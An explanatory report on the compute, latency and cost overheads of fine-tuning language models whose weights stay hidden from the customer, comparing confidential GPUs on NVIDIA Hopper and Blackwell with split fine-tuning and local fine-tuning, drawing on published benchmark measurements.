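# The compute, latency and cost overheads of fine-tuning with hidden weights: confidential GPUs and split fine-tuning

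## Fine-tuning a model whose weights stay hidden

Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model, usually on a much smaller set of examples chosen for one job. After its first training, a large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can do many kinds of task. A law firm that wants contracts in its own style, or a bank that sorts complaints by its own categories, can continue the training on its own documents until the model does that job well. Training adjusts the model's weights (also called parameters), the billions of numbers that store what it has learned. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model, change it or pass it on.

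Fine-tuning becomes difficult when the weights belong to a model owner and the documents belong to a customer. *A Survey on Split Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes two obstacles for customers. Small and medium-sized firms cannot afford to train all the weights of a model that has tens to hundreds of billions of them, and firms hesitate to upload sensitive data to someone else's cloud.

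The model's owner has worries too, most obviously about money. *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads*, a post by Confidential AI, which sells this kind of protection, gives the example of a developer who spends millions training a specialised model and licenses it to a customer, who could then copy the weights and stop paying. The owner may also worry about safety. Microsoft and NVIDIA warn in a joint paper, summarised in Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026), that whoever holds the weights can alter or remove a model's safety behaviour. Fine-tuning alone can weaken those protections without making the model worse at its tasks.

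Customers commonly send their data to the model's owner. OpenAI, for example, fine-tunes its GPT models on data that customers submit, and the customers can use the result only through OpenAI's online interface. Jin, Zhang and colleagues point out in *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) that these customers cannot check whether the provider did the training they asked for. *Offsite-Tuning* (2023) was an early paper on the harder case, in which the customer cannot share the data and the owner cannot share the model. It gives the customer a smaller, weaker stand-in to train on, whereas the methods below use the real model.

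### What a training step does

Training repeats a short cycle thousands of times. In the forward pass, a batch of examples goes through the model's layers in order, and each layer computes intermediate numbers, called activations, for the next layer to use. The last layer produces a prediction for every token (a word or piece of a word), and the software measures how far the predictions are from the actual text. In the backward pass, the software works from the last layer to the first and calculates how a small change in each weight would change that error. These results are the gradients. A program called the optimizer then uses them to adjust the weights slightly to reduce the error.

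Jin and colleagues describe training layer by layer. In the forward pass, a layer with weights θ computes y = f(x; θ). In the backward pass, it computes two gradients of the error E. It passes ∂E/∂x to the previous layer, and the optimizer combines ∂E/∂θ with the learning rate and a running record of past gradients to update θ.

Full fine-tuning updates every weight. With AdamW, a common optimizer, it stores four numbers per weight (the weight, its gradient and two running averages), while running the model needs only one. At two bytes per number, the weights of a 30-billion-parameter model take 60 gigabytes, and full fine-tuning takes about 240 gigabytes plus memory for activations, which grows with the number and length of the examples in the batch. NVIDIA's H100, a common data-centre GPU, has 80 gigabytes.

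Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) cuts most of this by keeping the original weights fixed and training small matrices added to them. For a layer with a d-by-d weight matrix W, LoRA trains two thin matrices, B (d by r) and A (r by d), and the layer computes with W + BA. With d = 4,096 and r = 16, W holds about 16.8 million numbers, while A and B together hold about 131,000, less than 1% as many. The GPU has to keep gradients and optimizer records only for A and B, so these shrink in proportion.

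LoRA still requires the weights, though, because both the forward and backward passes run through all of W, so the machine doing the computing must hold W in readable form. W also still takes up GPU memory. When Tan, Tan and colleagues (2025) ran LoRA on a 30-billion-weight model in *PipeLLM*, using the largest batches they could, a single H100 had to keep moving data to the computer's main memory and back. This slows training on any machine, but more so on a protected one, where everything leaving the GPU must first be encrypted.

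### Three routes and who trusts whom

| Route | Who runs the hardware | Who can read the weights | Who can read the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local fine-tuning | The customer, on owned or rented machines | Anyone, since the owner has published them | The customer, and possibly the landlord of a rented machine |
| Confidential GPU | The customer, or a host the customer picks | The model owner only | The customer only |
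| Split fine-tuning | The model owner for most layers, the customer for a few | The model owner; the customer has only the layers it runs | The customer; the owner sees activations, which can give the text away |

Local fine-tuning means training an open-weight model, one whose weights anybody may download, on hardware the customer owns or rents. It needs no special protection because nothing has to be hidden from the customer. The Atlantic Council's *The best AI you can own is Chinese* argues for this approach because both the model and the data stay under the user's control on hardware the user owns. The customer has fewer models to choose from, although the choice is better than it used to be. In mid-July 2026 Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, ranked fourth of all models on the independent Artificial Analysis index, and Moonshot had promised to publish its weights. Local fine-tuning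 can still require a very large machine. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, which at one byte each would fill the memory of 35 H100s before training began.

A confidential GPU keeps the owner's weights secret on a machine the owner does not control. It relies on an enclave (also called a trusted execution environment), a part of the computer that the hardware isolates so that the machine's operator cannot read or alter what happens inside. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026), such hardware encrypts the memory with keys that the operating system never has, detects tampering, and produces a signed measurement of the software loaded at launch. Checking this measurement before trusting the machine is called attestation. The H100 and some later NVIDIA GPUs can join an enclave when the operator switches on their confidential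 mode.

*Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker who may control all the ordinary software on the machine and may tap the wiring. Only the insides of the processor and GPU packages count as safe, so everything that passes between packages must be encrypted.

The same enclave hardware can protect either a customer's data or a model owner's weights. Most products on sale protect a customer's data from the company hosting the machine. For example, *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026) reports a promise by the AI company Cohere that neither it nor the cloud provider can see what customers send. In hidden-weight fine-tuning, the customer runs the machine, and the enclave has to keep the owner's weights from the customer.

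NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* (March 2026) describes a "three-way trust dilemma" among model owners, hardware operators and data owners. The model owner fears that an administrator will copy the weights, the operator fears that the model owner's software is malicious, and the data owner fears that either of them will look at or misuse the data. NVIDIA, which sells the GPUs, proposes to ship the model encrypted and release the key only after attestation. NVIDIA acknowledges that an operator can still refuse to run the job and that the enclave does not fix flaws in the approved program. The second gap is serious for fine-tuning, because a training program that can write its weights to a checkpoint could also write them to the wrong place.

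In September 2026 OPAQUE, another seller of confidential computing, released the Weight Custody Manifest, a standard for protecting a model's weights from the customer running it. According to Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, the job on the customer's machine first asks a key broker, a separate service, for a single-use challenge. The processor, and where required the GPU, then signs a report that ties the challenge to the exact software running. The broker checks that the signatures are valid and unrevoked and that the report is fresh. If everything meets the conditions the model owner approved, the broker sends the decryption key, sealed so that only that job can open it. Otherwise the customer has only encrypted files. The owner can also withdraw access later.

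OPAQUE says it ran the exchange on an H100 and on separate AMD and Intel servers. The public version is a developer preview. Its 91 tests use synthetic certificates and skip the GPU's cryptographic check, so passing them shows that the logic works but is not evidence about any particular machine.

Confidential AI found that a standard attestation report covers a whole virtual machine as it was at launch. Two programs started later on the same machine would therefore present the same report, and either could have collected the other's key. The company had to add a separate proof of which program was requesting a key. After this fix, a customer who runs the approved program with altered settings receives the encrypted weights but no key.

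*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes physical attacks that forged attestations for current server enclaves and passed NVIDIA's GPU check without the protection running. Intel and AMD treat such attacks as out of scope. A customer with the machine on site is better placed to try them than a cloud tenant, which may be why the nearest commercial offering leaves the machines under the provider's control. In December 2026 Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Anthropic announced that companies could run Claude in their own data centres. The customer provides space and power, and AWS installs and operates the machines (Wheatley, 2026, *AWS and Anthropic bring frontier AI to customers' on-premises environments*). AWS's hardware isolation was one reason Anthropic agreed, according to Infobae's *AWS permitirá ejecutar Claude dentro de los centros de datos* (2026), which cites TechCrunch.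 The announced uses are chat, coding and office work. Full fine-tuning would add a complication, because the new weights it creates are as valuable as the originals and must also stay sealed.

There is some disagreement about whether confidential machines can handle large training jobs. Jin and colleagues argued in March 2026 that fine-tuning a large model entirely inside an enclave is impractical because of memory and speed limits. They proposed training outside the enclave and rechecking samples of the work inside it. By June, Asad and Grunseid, who work for Confidential AI, had trained models of roughly 41 and 43 billion weights on eight protected GPUs and put the overhead at 10 to 13%. Training at that size is therefore possible, at least for a company with a strong incentive to tune the setup well.

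Split fine-tuning needs no special chips. The model owner keeps most of the layers on its own machines, the customer runs a few at the beginning and often a few at the end, and the two sides exchange activations and gradients over a network at every step. Apart from the few layers given to the customer, the weights are about as safe as if the owner had shared nothing, but the customer's data are less safe. *What Does the Server See?* (2026) examines how much of the customer's input leaks through the activations when the owner's server receives nothing else. Training makes the leak worse because a language model learns by predicting the next token, so the correct answers are the customer's own text shifted by one token. *Privacy-Preserving Split Learning for Federated LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) concludes that defences that only blur the activations are not enough.

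### Reading the overhead figures

Published figures for the cost of protection come in two forms that are easy to confuse. Throughput loss, written L here, is the share of training speed that protection takes away. Slowdown is the protected time divided by the unprotected time, on the same machine with confidential mode on and off. Speed is work divided by time, so

slowdown = 1/(1 − L), and L = 1 − 1/slowdown.

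A 30% loss of speed is a 1.43× slowdown (1/0.7). An 8.68× slowdown leaves about 12% of the speed (1/8.68), which is an 88% loss. The two measures nearly agree when the overhead is small (a 10% loss is a 1.11× slowdown) but differ widely when it is large.

| Measurement | Loss L | Slowdown | A ten-hour job takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid, training on eight GPUs, best case | 10% | 1.11× | 11 hours |
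| Tan and colleagues, LoRA on a 30-billion-weight model, one GPU | 36.2% | 1.57× | 16 hours |
| Lee and colleagues, four GPUs, average over several models | 88% | 8.68× | 87 hours |
| Lee and colleagues, four GPUs, worst model | 97.6% | 41.6× | 17 days |

Sources report overhead both as lost speed and as added time, sometimes within a single paper. Asad and Grunseid use the label "CC tax" for a 1.50× slowdown in one table and a 34.4% loss in another. These are almost the same penalty, since a 1.50× slowdown is a loss of about 33%. Tan and colleagues call the same 52.8% a throughput drop in one place and a latency overhead in another. A job would take 2.1 times as long if the figure is a throughput drop, but 1.5 times as long if it is added latency. Their worst result, an 88.2% loss when running a model too big for the GPU, is an 8.5× slowdown, close to the 8.68× average that Lee and colleagues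 report. Tan's slowdown comes from one GPU moving weights to and from main memory, while Lee's comes from four GPUs exchanging gradients.

Attestation is typically a single check at start-up, according to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, so its overhead does not grow with the job. Encryption and network delay add overhead at every step, and the amount depends on the model, the batch and the number of GPUs. Local fine-tuning has none of these overheads, but it works only with open models, and the customer must find hardware big enough to hold one. At what job sizes do the protected routes compete with local fine-tuning?

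## Where a confidential GPU loses time

Confidential mode slows the movement of data and commands between the processor and the GPU, or between one GPU and another, but it barely slows the GPU's own computing. Two fine-tuning jobs of the same length can therefore have very different overheads, depending on how much of this communication they do. In *Dissecting Performance Overheads of Confidential Computing on GPU-based Systems*, Yang, Sonji and Jog ran standard GPU test programs on an H100 and found that the GPU's own computing took only 0.48% longer on average with confidential mode on.

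Once the weights are in GPU memory, a confidential GPU can read them at its usual speed, because NVIDIA leaves that memory unencrypted. This high-bandwidth memory is made of stacks of memory chips inside the same package as the GPU chip. Yang and colleagues explain that the wiring inside the package is so fine that an attacker is unlikely to be able to tap it.

The measurements below cover two generations of NVIDIA GPU, Hopper (the H100 and H200) and the newer Blackwell (the B200 and B300). Much of the Blackwell evidence comes from companies that sell confidential computing. For example, *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?* (Verma and Drean, 2026) was written at Tinfoil, which runs AI models inside enclaves for its customers.

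### Copying data to the GPU

A GPU normally fetches data directly from main memory over PCIe, the standard link between a computer's main parts. It cannot do this from an enclave, because the processor blocks all outside devices from the enclave's private memory. The driver (the software that operates the GPU) therefore passes data through a bounce buffer, an area of shared memory that anyone controlling the machine can read.

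Yang and colleagues describe a copy to the GPU in five steps. The program prepares the data in private memory. The processor encrypts it there, then copies the encrypted version into the bounce buffer. The GPU fetches it over PCIe, decrypts it and stores it in its own memory. Results return by the reverse path. A large copy is processed in many small pieces. Asad and Grunseid traced 8.25 GiB of data coming out of a B200 and counted 17,505 decryption calls of about 517 KB each.

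The encryption also keeps the pieces in a fixed order. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) explains that the processor and the GPU each keep a counter that goes up by one with every message, and that each message's encryption depends on its number. If an attacker records a message and sends it again, the numbers no longer match and decryption fails. But the fixed order also makes it hard for the processor to encrypt data before the GPU requests it. Tan and colleagues point out that one wrong guess about the GPU's next request can make everything encrypted after it unusable.

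| Copying into the GPU | GPU | Unprotected | Confidential mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tan and colleagues | H100 | 55.3 GB/s | 5.8 GB/s |
| Asad and Grunseid, test by copy size | B200 | not given | about 10 GB/s |
| Asad and Grunseid, separate figure | B200 | 51.6 GB/s | 3.5 GB/s |
| Verma and Drean, pinned memory | B300 | 55.7 GB/s | 4–11 GB/s |
| Verma and Drean, ordinary memory | B300 | 19.2 GB/s | 15.0 GB/s |

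The bottleneck is encryption on the processor. Yang and colleagues copied data into their H100 at 3.03 GB/s at most, and a single core of their processor could encrypt only 3.36 GB/s. They had fixed the clock at 2.1 GHz to get stable timings, which probably explains part of the gap between their figure and the others. More cores do not help, because the driver runs one encrypted session per GPU, on one core, as Asad and Grunseid found. Copying reached 10.2 GB/s from a single thread but only 5.4 GB/s from sixteen threads at once. A machine with eight GPUs can use eight cores for encryption, but only one for each GPU.

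Asad and Grunseid report two B200 figures that differ by a factor of three, and do not reconcile them. The wide range that Verma and Drean report suggests the speed depends a good deal on the setup. Estimates that use 10 GB/s are therefore somewhat optimistic.

Pinning memory also stops helping in confidential mode. Programmers usually "pin" memory, or lock it in place, so that the GPU can read it directly at full speed. In confidential mode the GPU cannot read it directly, and on the B300 pinned memory was slower than ordinary memory. Verma and Drean do not know why, but guess that NVIDIA has not tuned the path for pinned memory. On the H100, Yang and colleagues found no difference between the two.

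The program also has to wait for each copy, because the processor encrypts the data before the copy request returns. Without protection, the program carries on while the GPU fetches the data in the background. Tan and colleagues found that a request to copy 32 MB took 1.43 µs (millionths of a second) to return without protection and 5,252 µs with it. The GPU may end up idle if the program would otherwise have spent that time preparing the GPU's next piece of work.

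How much this slows fine-tuning depends on how much data each step copies. A batch of eight examples of 2,048 tokens each is only 128 KB at eight bytes per token. Tan and colleagues measured about 23 µs for a copy of that size on a protected H100, which is negligible compared with a training step that lasts a tenth of a second or more. But if the model does not fit in GPU memory and the software must copy 60 GB of weights from main memory at every step, the copying alone takes about 10 seconds at 5.8 GB/s, compared with about 1 second without protection.

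Automatic copying loses much more time. NVIDIA's software can move data between main memory and GPU memory whenever a program accesses it, without the programmer requesting each copy. In confidential mode every such move needs encryption, and Yang and colleagues found that GPU functions relying on this feature ran about 189 times slower on average, with slowdowns ranging from 1.08 times to about 164,000 times depending on the program. Before fine-tuning on a confidential GPU, it is worth checking that the training software does not use this feature.

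### Launching work on the GPU

A GPU runs small functions called kernels, such as one that multiplies two matrices. The CPU starts each kernel with a separate command, called a kernel launch, and a training step can take hundreds or thousands of launches. Each command crosses from the enclave to the GPU, and it takes much longer in confidential mode even though it carries very little data.

Asad and Grunseid measured the delay with a minimal test program with no AI framework. On a B200, confidential mode raised the time for one launch from 3.45 µs to 15.7 µs, an increase of about 12 µs. Waiting for the GPU to finish took about as long in either mode (1.62 against 1.67 µs), so the delay lies in sending the command. When all eight GPUs of the machine belonged to one protected group, the figure rose to about 31 µs per launch, so they call 12 µs a floor.

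| Cost of one kernel launch | Unprotected | Confidential mode | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid, one B200 | 3.45 µs | 15.7 µs | 4.6× |
| Verma and Drean, B300 | 7.4 µs | 26 µs | 3.5× |
| Verma and Drean, Hopper | not given | not given | about 2.0× |
| Yang and colleagues, H100, average | not given | not given | 1.42× |

Launches are clearly slower on Blackwell than on Hopper. Verma and Drean found that the overhead on Blackwell doubled when they went from one GPU to two, with no such jump on Hopper. They call the cause "a bit of mystery".

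The sources also disagree about why launches are slow. Yang and colleagues recorded processor activity during a launch and found many extra calls from the enclave to the software that hosts it, including calls to set up a bounce buffer and to turn private memory into shared memory. Asad and Grunseid blame the encrypted command channel to a small control processor on the GPU. Verma and Drean found that most of the extra time passes before encryption starts. These explanations could all be partly true, since the three groups used different GPUs and drivers. All three agree that encryption accounts for little of the extra time, so a faster cipher would not help much.

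In principle, programs can reduce this slowdown by using a feature of CUDA, the NVIDIA software that controls the GPU. CUDA can record a fixed sequence of launches as a "graph" that the processor starts with a single command. Asad and Grunseid tested this with a program that imitates a language model producing text, with about 181 launches per step. When the program launched the kernels one by one, each step took 2,644 µs without protection and 6,358 µs with it, a 2.4× slowdown. When it launched the whole step as one graph, the times were 2,500 and 2,589 µs, a 1.04× slowdown.

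In practice, frameworks often record a step in pieces, which leaves many launches. For example, Asad and Grunseid note that vLLM, a popular program for running language models, splits its graph at every attention layer and still makes about 185 launches per step. A graph also replays the same operations on data of the same shape, so a training program whose batches vary in length has to pad them or keep several graphs. PyTorch, the usual framework for fine-tuning, launches kernels one at a time unless the programmer arranges otherwise.

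Another option is to merge several kernels into one. Yang and colleagues found that a moderate amount of merging worked better than merging everything. This is because the first launch of any new kernel is far slower than later ones, and merging everything into one kernel made that first launch even slower.

### Traffic between GPUs

A model that does not fit on one GPU must be split across several, which then exchange partial results over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast direct link between GPUs. The most common exchange is the all-reduce, in which the GPUs sum their partial results and each receives the total.

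On Hopper, according to Nertney and Mandakolathur, all eight GPUs of a machine go to a single enclave and the data between them travels unencrypted. Blackwell encrypts it. This matters for hidden weights because some training software splits the weights among the GPUs and passes them around as each layer needs them. On a Hopper machine in the customer's own building, those weights would cross the links in readable form, and their secrecy would depend on nobody tapping the links.

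One would expect Blackwell to be much slower here, but the gap is small.

| GPU-to-GPU traffic (Verma and Drean) | Hopper | Blackwell |
|---|---|---|
| NVLink encryption | no | yes |
| Bandwidth kept on large transfers | 94% | 89% |
| Added delay per small exchange (up to 1 MB) | 9–13 µs | 10–15 µs |

The added delay is the same for every exchange, however small. Because encrypting the links barely changes it, Verma and Drean conclude that it comes from the GPU's security firmware setting up each exchange. They inferred this without being able to look inside the firmware, but Asad and Grunseid found a similar delay on the B200, where the time for a small write from one GPU to another rose from 3.7 to 14.5 µs.

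The delay added to each exchange, typically about 12 µs, matters most when exchanges are small. Asad and Grunseid measured an all-reduce speed of 156 GB/s in confidential mode on four B200s, at which about 2 MB can cross in 12 µs. An exchange much smaller than that spends most of its time on the delay, while a 1 GB exchange takes over 6 ms, which makes the delay negligible. Large exchanges lose time mainly to reduced bandwidth. The same test ran at 185 GB/s without protection, so the loss is nearly 16%, although the paper describes it as about 10%.

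### Features that stop working

Confidential mode also disables some features that speed up large training jobs. The resulting slowdown is harder to quantify because it depends on whether a program used those features.

Confidential Blackwell GPUs lose in-switch reduction. NVSwitch, the chip where the NVLink cables meet, can normally do the additions of an all-reduce itself, so each GPU sends its numbers once and gets back the sum. Blackwell's design treats the switch as untrusted, so the switch only handles encrypted numbers, which it cannot add. The GPUs have to pass the data among themselves and do the sums. With eight GPUs in a ring, each one sends 1.75 times the size of the data instead of sending it once. Hopper's design treats the switch as trusted and keeps the feature. Verma and Drean attribute Blackwell's higher overhead in their tests, compared with Hopper, to this loss and to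 slower launches. They expect NVIDIA to fix the launches but regard the loss of in-switch reduction as built into the design.

The second loss affects jobs that need more than one machine. In ordinary clusters, a network card can write straight into GPU memory, which NVIDIA calls GPUDirect RDMA. Confidential mode blocks this, so data moving between machines goes from GPU to processor, across the network, and from processor to GPU, using the slow encrypted path at both ends. Asad and Grunseid did not measure the effect, but the encrypted path would probably limit transfers, because it carries about 10 GB/s per GPU at best, while a 400-gigabit network card carries 50 GB/s. A machine with eight B200s has about 1,460 GB of GPU memory, so a model the size of Kimi K3, at one byte per weight, would need at least two such machines and would run into this limit.

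Confidential mode also disables the GPU's performance counters, because an attacker could use them to work out what the GPU is doing. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe a developer mode that turns the counters back on but keeps the encryption paths running, and Yang and colleagues used it for their study. In normal confidential mode even the usual timers are unreliable, and Asad and Grunseid sometimes got negative times. Some programs time several versions of a kernel and pick the fastest, and unreliable timers can make them pick a slow one. Asad and Grunseid had to switch such a program to a different clock on the GPU.

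An earlier test can leave a GPU in a bad state, which makes the next test look slower than it is. In one study, an early run showed a 16% overhead for a job whose real overhead was 2%, so every later run started after a reboot. Published overheads from less careful tests may be too high for the same reason.

### Adding up a training step

These costs can be combined into a rough formula for the time of one step:

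protected step time ≈ T + n × a + B ÷ W + x × t

T is the step time without protection, excluding bulk copies. The number of kernel launches is n, and a is the time added to each. B is the number of bytes copied between processor and GPU, and W is the encrypted copy speed. The number of exchanges between GPUs is x, and t is the fixed time added to each. For large exchanges, the estimate should also include an extra 10 to 20% of their transfer time, because t covers only the fixed part.

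The formula underestimates the slowdown of the B200 test program described above. The program ran on one GPU, so there were no exchanges, and it copied very little data. That leaves T = 2,644 µs and 181 launches at an added 12.25 µs each, or 2,217 µs for all the launches. The formula therefore predicts a protected step of about 4,860 µs, 1.8 times the unprotected one, but the measured step took 6,358 µs. Asad and Grunseid present launch overhead as the full explanation, but at 12 µs per launch it accounts for only about 60% of the added time. Each launch would have to add about 20 µs to account for all of it. That is plausible, given the 31 µs they measured in a group of eight GPUs, but it would mean that the simple test understates the time that launches add in a more realistic program.

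For the version recorded as a single graph, the formula predicts almost no added time, and the measured addition was 89 µs, or 3.6%.

The formula can also be too pessimistic, because launches overlap with computing. The processor sends commands without waiting for earlier kernels to finish, so commands queue up on the GPU. In the B200 test, an average kernel ran for about 14 µs. Without protection, the processor could launch a kernel every 3.45 µs, so the GPU always had work waiting. With protection, each launch took 15.7 µs, and the GPU kept running out of work. If the kernels had been ten times longer, the processor would have stayed ahead even in confidential mode, and the slow launches would hardly have slowed the program. Among the programs Yang and colleagues tested, those with long kernels barely slowed down, while those with many short ones were limited by their launches.

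The relative slowdown therefore depends heavily on batch size. At 12.25 µs each, 3,000 launches would add about 37 milliseconds to a training step if none of that time overlapped. That would lengthen a 2-second step by under 2% but a 0.1-second step by 37%. Larger batches or longer examples give each kernel more work without adding many launches. LoRA reduces the arithmetic but needs most of the same launches. Verma and Drean give this as the reason that LoRA lost about 30% of its speed on their eight-GPU machines, while full fine-tuning lost about 20%.

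Unlike the launch term, the copy term depends on whether the model fits in GPU memory. It is close to zero if the model fits, but it can be several times larger than everything else if it doesn't, as in the example of 60 GB per step. In that case, bigger batches may make it worse by leaving less room for the weights.

### Costs that come once per job

Some delays occur only at start-up. Before any program can use a confidential GPU, its firmware has to pass a signature check, and the driver and the GPU have to agree on encryption keys. The GPU also has to pass attestation before it accepts programs, according to Nertney and Mandakolathur. Asad and Grunseid did not time attestation or the start-up of the enclave, and NVIDIA gives no figures for them. These delays could add up for a customer who starts a fresh enclave for each of many short tests.

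The weights then have to be loaded. A model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 GB at two bytes each, which takes 14 seconds to load at 10 GB/s, against under 3 seconds at the unprotected speed. At the 3.5 GB/s that Asad and Grunseid also report, it would take 40 seconds. If the weights are spread over eight GPUs, loading can be up to eight times faster, provided the disk keeps up, because each GPU has its own encrypted path. In a ten-hour job, 14 seconds is 0.04% of the time. These figures exclude the processor time the enclave needs to decrypt the model owner's files before copying them.

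In full fine-tuning, saving a checkpoint of the 70-billion-weight model sends another 140 GB from the GPU back through the bounce buffer, and the data must be encrypted again for storage. A LoRA checkpoint is small enough to save in a moment.

Yang and colleagues found that reserving GPU memory took 5.7 times as long in confidential mode, and releasing it took 10.5 times as long. Training frameworks such as PyTorch usually keep and reuse the memory they reserve, so most of this extra time occurs in the first few steps.

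Confidential mode uses little GPU memory. According to Asad and Grunseid, the driver reserves a fixed 700 MB on a B200, or 0.4% of the about 183 GB that programs can use. This could still matter for a job that only just fits, since a program that runs out of GPU memory either fails or starts moving data to main memory.

### Encryption at the edge of the chip

The bounce buffer exists because the enclave cannot yet trust the GPU to read its private memory. Chip makers have designed TEE-I/O to remove this limit by combining two standards. TDISP lets an enclave check a device and then give it direct access to private memory, and IDE encrypts the PCIe link in hardware at both ends. Nertney and Mandakolathur expect TEE-I/O to make copies faster, since the processor no longer has to encrypt data or copy it to a shared area first. Asad and Grunseid expect pinned memory and GPUDirect RDMA to work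 again if the network card supports the same standards.

The copy term in the formula should then shrink to near its unprotected size. The effect on launches is less clear. If Yang and colleagues are right that much of the added launch time comes from setting up shared memory and calling out of the enclave, direct access should remove a good part of it. If it comes mainly from the encrypted command channel inside the GPU, as Asad and Grunseid believe, it may remain. TEE-I/O would not remove the slowdown in GPU-to-GPU exchanges or restore in-switch reduction, because neither problem involves PCIe.

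Blackwell GPUs have the hardware to avoid the bounce buffer, but using it requires a compatible processor, new firmware and a new driver, and any PCIe switch between the processor and GPU must support the feature too. In August 2025, Nertney and Mandakolathur described the feature as a future alternative for the B200. In June 2026, Asad and Grunseid reported that support was not yet shipping for their B200 machine, and Verma and Drean were waiting for Linux support, among other things. It is therefore safer to assume that fine-tuning on Blackwell will use the bounce buffer unless the supplier can show otherwise.

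VentureBeat describes the NVL72 system in NVIDIA's next generation, Vera Rubin, as the first to encrypt every link between the 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs in a cabinet. NVIDIA reports that production is ramping up, with racks running at CoreWeave, Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure, Oracle and Nebius. In *Confidential AI Solutions*, NVIDIA promises performance close to unencrypted speed across the whole cabinet. There is reason to wait for outside measurements, because NVIDIA promised nearly the same of Blackwell, and Verma and Drean still lost over a fifth of their training speed on it.

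In October 2026 NVIDIA introduced Confidential Bare Metal, which provides confidential computing without a virtual machine. It lets developers of leading models run them on dedicated servers owned by cloud providers or other companies while keeping the model and data protected, according to 界面新闻's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026). This is close to what a model owner with hidden weights needs. It might also speed up launches, if calls out of the virtual machine are what slows them down.

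## Fine-tuning on one confidential GPU

A single GPU has no GPU-to-GPU traffic to encrypt, so the overhead depends mainly on whether the weights, activations and optimizer state fit in GPU memory. If they fit, each training step sends little more than token IDs and commands between the CPU and the GPU. If they don't, the training software keeps some of the weights in main memory and, at every step, copies them over the slow encrypted path as the GPU reaches each layer.

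The table roughly estimates the largest model that fits on one GPU if activations take up a fifth of the memory. The estimates use eight bytes per weight for full fine-tuning, two for ordinary LoRA, and half a byte for LoRA on weights rounded to four bits.

| GPU | Full fine-tuning | LoRA, 16-bit weights | LoRA, 4-bit weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, 80 GB | 8 billion weights | 32 billion | 128 billion |
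| H200, 141 GB | 14 billion | 56 billion | 225 billion |
| B200, 183 GB | 18 billion | 73 billion | 290 billion |

Large batches can need far more than a fifth of the memory, so even a model well inside these limits can overflow.

### When the weights do not fit

The clearest published test of fine-tuning on one confidential GPU is a LoRA experiment by Tan and colleagues on an 80 GB H100. They used PEFT, a common open-source library for LoRA, and DeepSpeed, which can move weights to main memory when the GPU is full. They trained OPT-30B and OPT-13B, older open models from Meta with 30 and 13 billion weights, on about 6,000 UltraChat conversations. Confidential mode cut throughput by 36.2% on OPT-30B and 14.0% on OPT-13B.

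These figures come from runs with the batch size set to the maximum to force swapping, so they are not typical of LoRA. The weights of OPT-13B take up only 26 GB, a third of the H100's memory, and a smaller batch would probably have avoided most of the copying. Moving some weights out of GPU memory to make room for a larger batch can raise throughput on an ordinary GPU, but it can be a poor choice in confidential mode.

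These losses probably came from a modest amount of copying. Tan and colleagues measured copying speeds of 55.3 GB/s without protection and 5.8 GB/s in confidential mode, so each gigabyte takes about 0.15 seconds longer in confidential mode. The OPT-30B job took 1.57 times as long with protection. If copying did not overlap with computing, that slowdown implies about 3.7 GB of copying for every second of unprotected training, which would have taken only about 7% of the time without protection.

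*Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (2025) supports the same point. It tested a single H100 that had to swap whole models in and out of memory to answer requests. Throughput was 45 to 70% higher with confidential mode off, which means that turning it on reduced throughput by 31 to 41%.

Tan and colleagues' remedy, PipeLLM, encrypts the weights before the GPU needs them. It can do this because training goes through the layers in the same order at every step. If layers 1, 3 and 4 are in main memory, for example, the CPU can encrypt layer 3 while the GPU works on layer 1. PipeLLM can also use several CPU cores for encryption, which NVIDIA's software does not do by default.

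The main difficulty is predicting the message counter, because small copies, such as those of token IDs, also advance it. PipeLLM therefore encrypts the weights with a counter value slightly higher than the predicted one, then sends one-byte dummy copies until the counter catches up. If the software requests a group of layers in a different order than predicted, PipeLLM can often reorder the copies within the group rather than encrypt them again. It also write-protects the original weights in main memory, so if the program tries to change them, the processor raises an error and PipeLLM discards the outdated encrypted copy.

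Tan and colleagues show PipeLLM's fine-tuning results only in a bar chart. Their text gives a single bound for all their tests, including serving, which is a loss of less than 19.6%. For OPT-30B, that means a slowdown of at most 1.24×, compared with 1.57× without PipeLLM. For OPT-13B the bound is uninformative, since the loss was only 14.0% without PipeLLM. Tan and colleagues attribute most of the remaining loss to the copy speed, which is limited to about 40 GB/s in confidential mode even when encryption doesn't slow it. Based on the estimate of 3.7 GB per second, a perfect version of PipeLLM would slow the OPT-30B job by only about 3%.

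The original weights are encrypted again at every step, even though LoRA never changes them, because reusing an encrypted copy would let an attacker recognise repeated data or replay old messages. Tan and colleagues suggest that future confidential GPUs could support safe reuse for swapped data.

PipeLLM's dummy copies slightly weaken security by letting an observer see when the software is swapping and how often its predictions are wrong. Tan and colleagues leave open whether this matters. A model owner would also have to review PipeLLM before approving it for attestation, because it replaces part of the code that encrypts the weights.

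### When the training data is large

A model that fits in memory can still run slowly if each batch of training data is large. *Fastrack* (Wang, Rajat and colleagues, 2024) measured this on an H100 with three models, none of them a language model. ResNet-50 classifies images, GraphSAGE sorts products into categories using a network of related products, and a "two-tower" network recommends films.

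| Model | Data transfer per batch, unprotected | Data transfer, protected | Whole training step, unprotected | Whole step, protected | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.31 ms | 3.96 ms | 35.8 ms | 39.5 ms | 1.10× |
| GraphSAGE | 2.1 ms | 32.6 ms | 8.7 ms | 39.2 ms | 4.5× |
| Two-tower | 2.2 ms | 51.4 ms | 35.6 ms | 85.0 ms | 2.4× |

GraphSAGE suffers most because it has so little computing to do. The GPU finishes each batch quickly and then waits for the next one.

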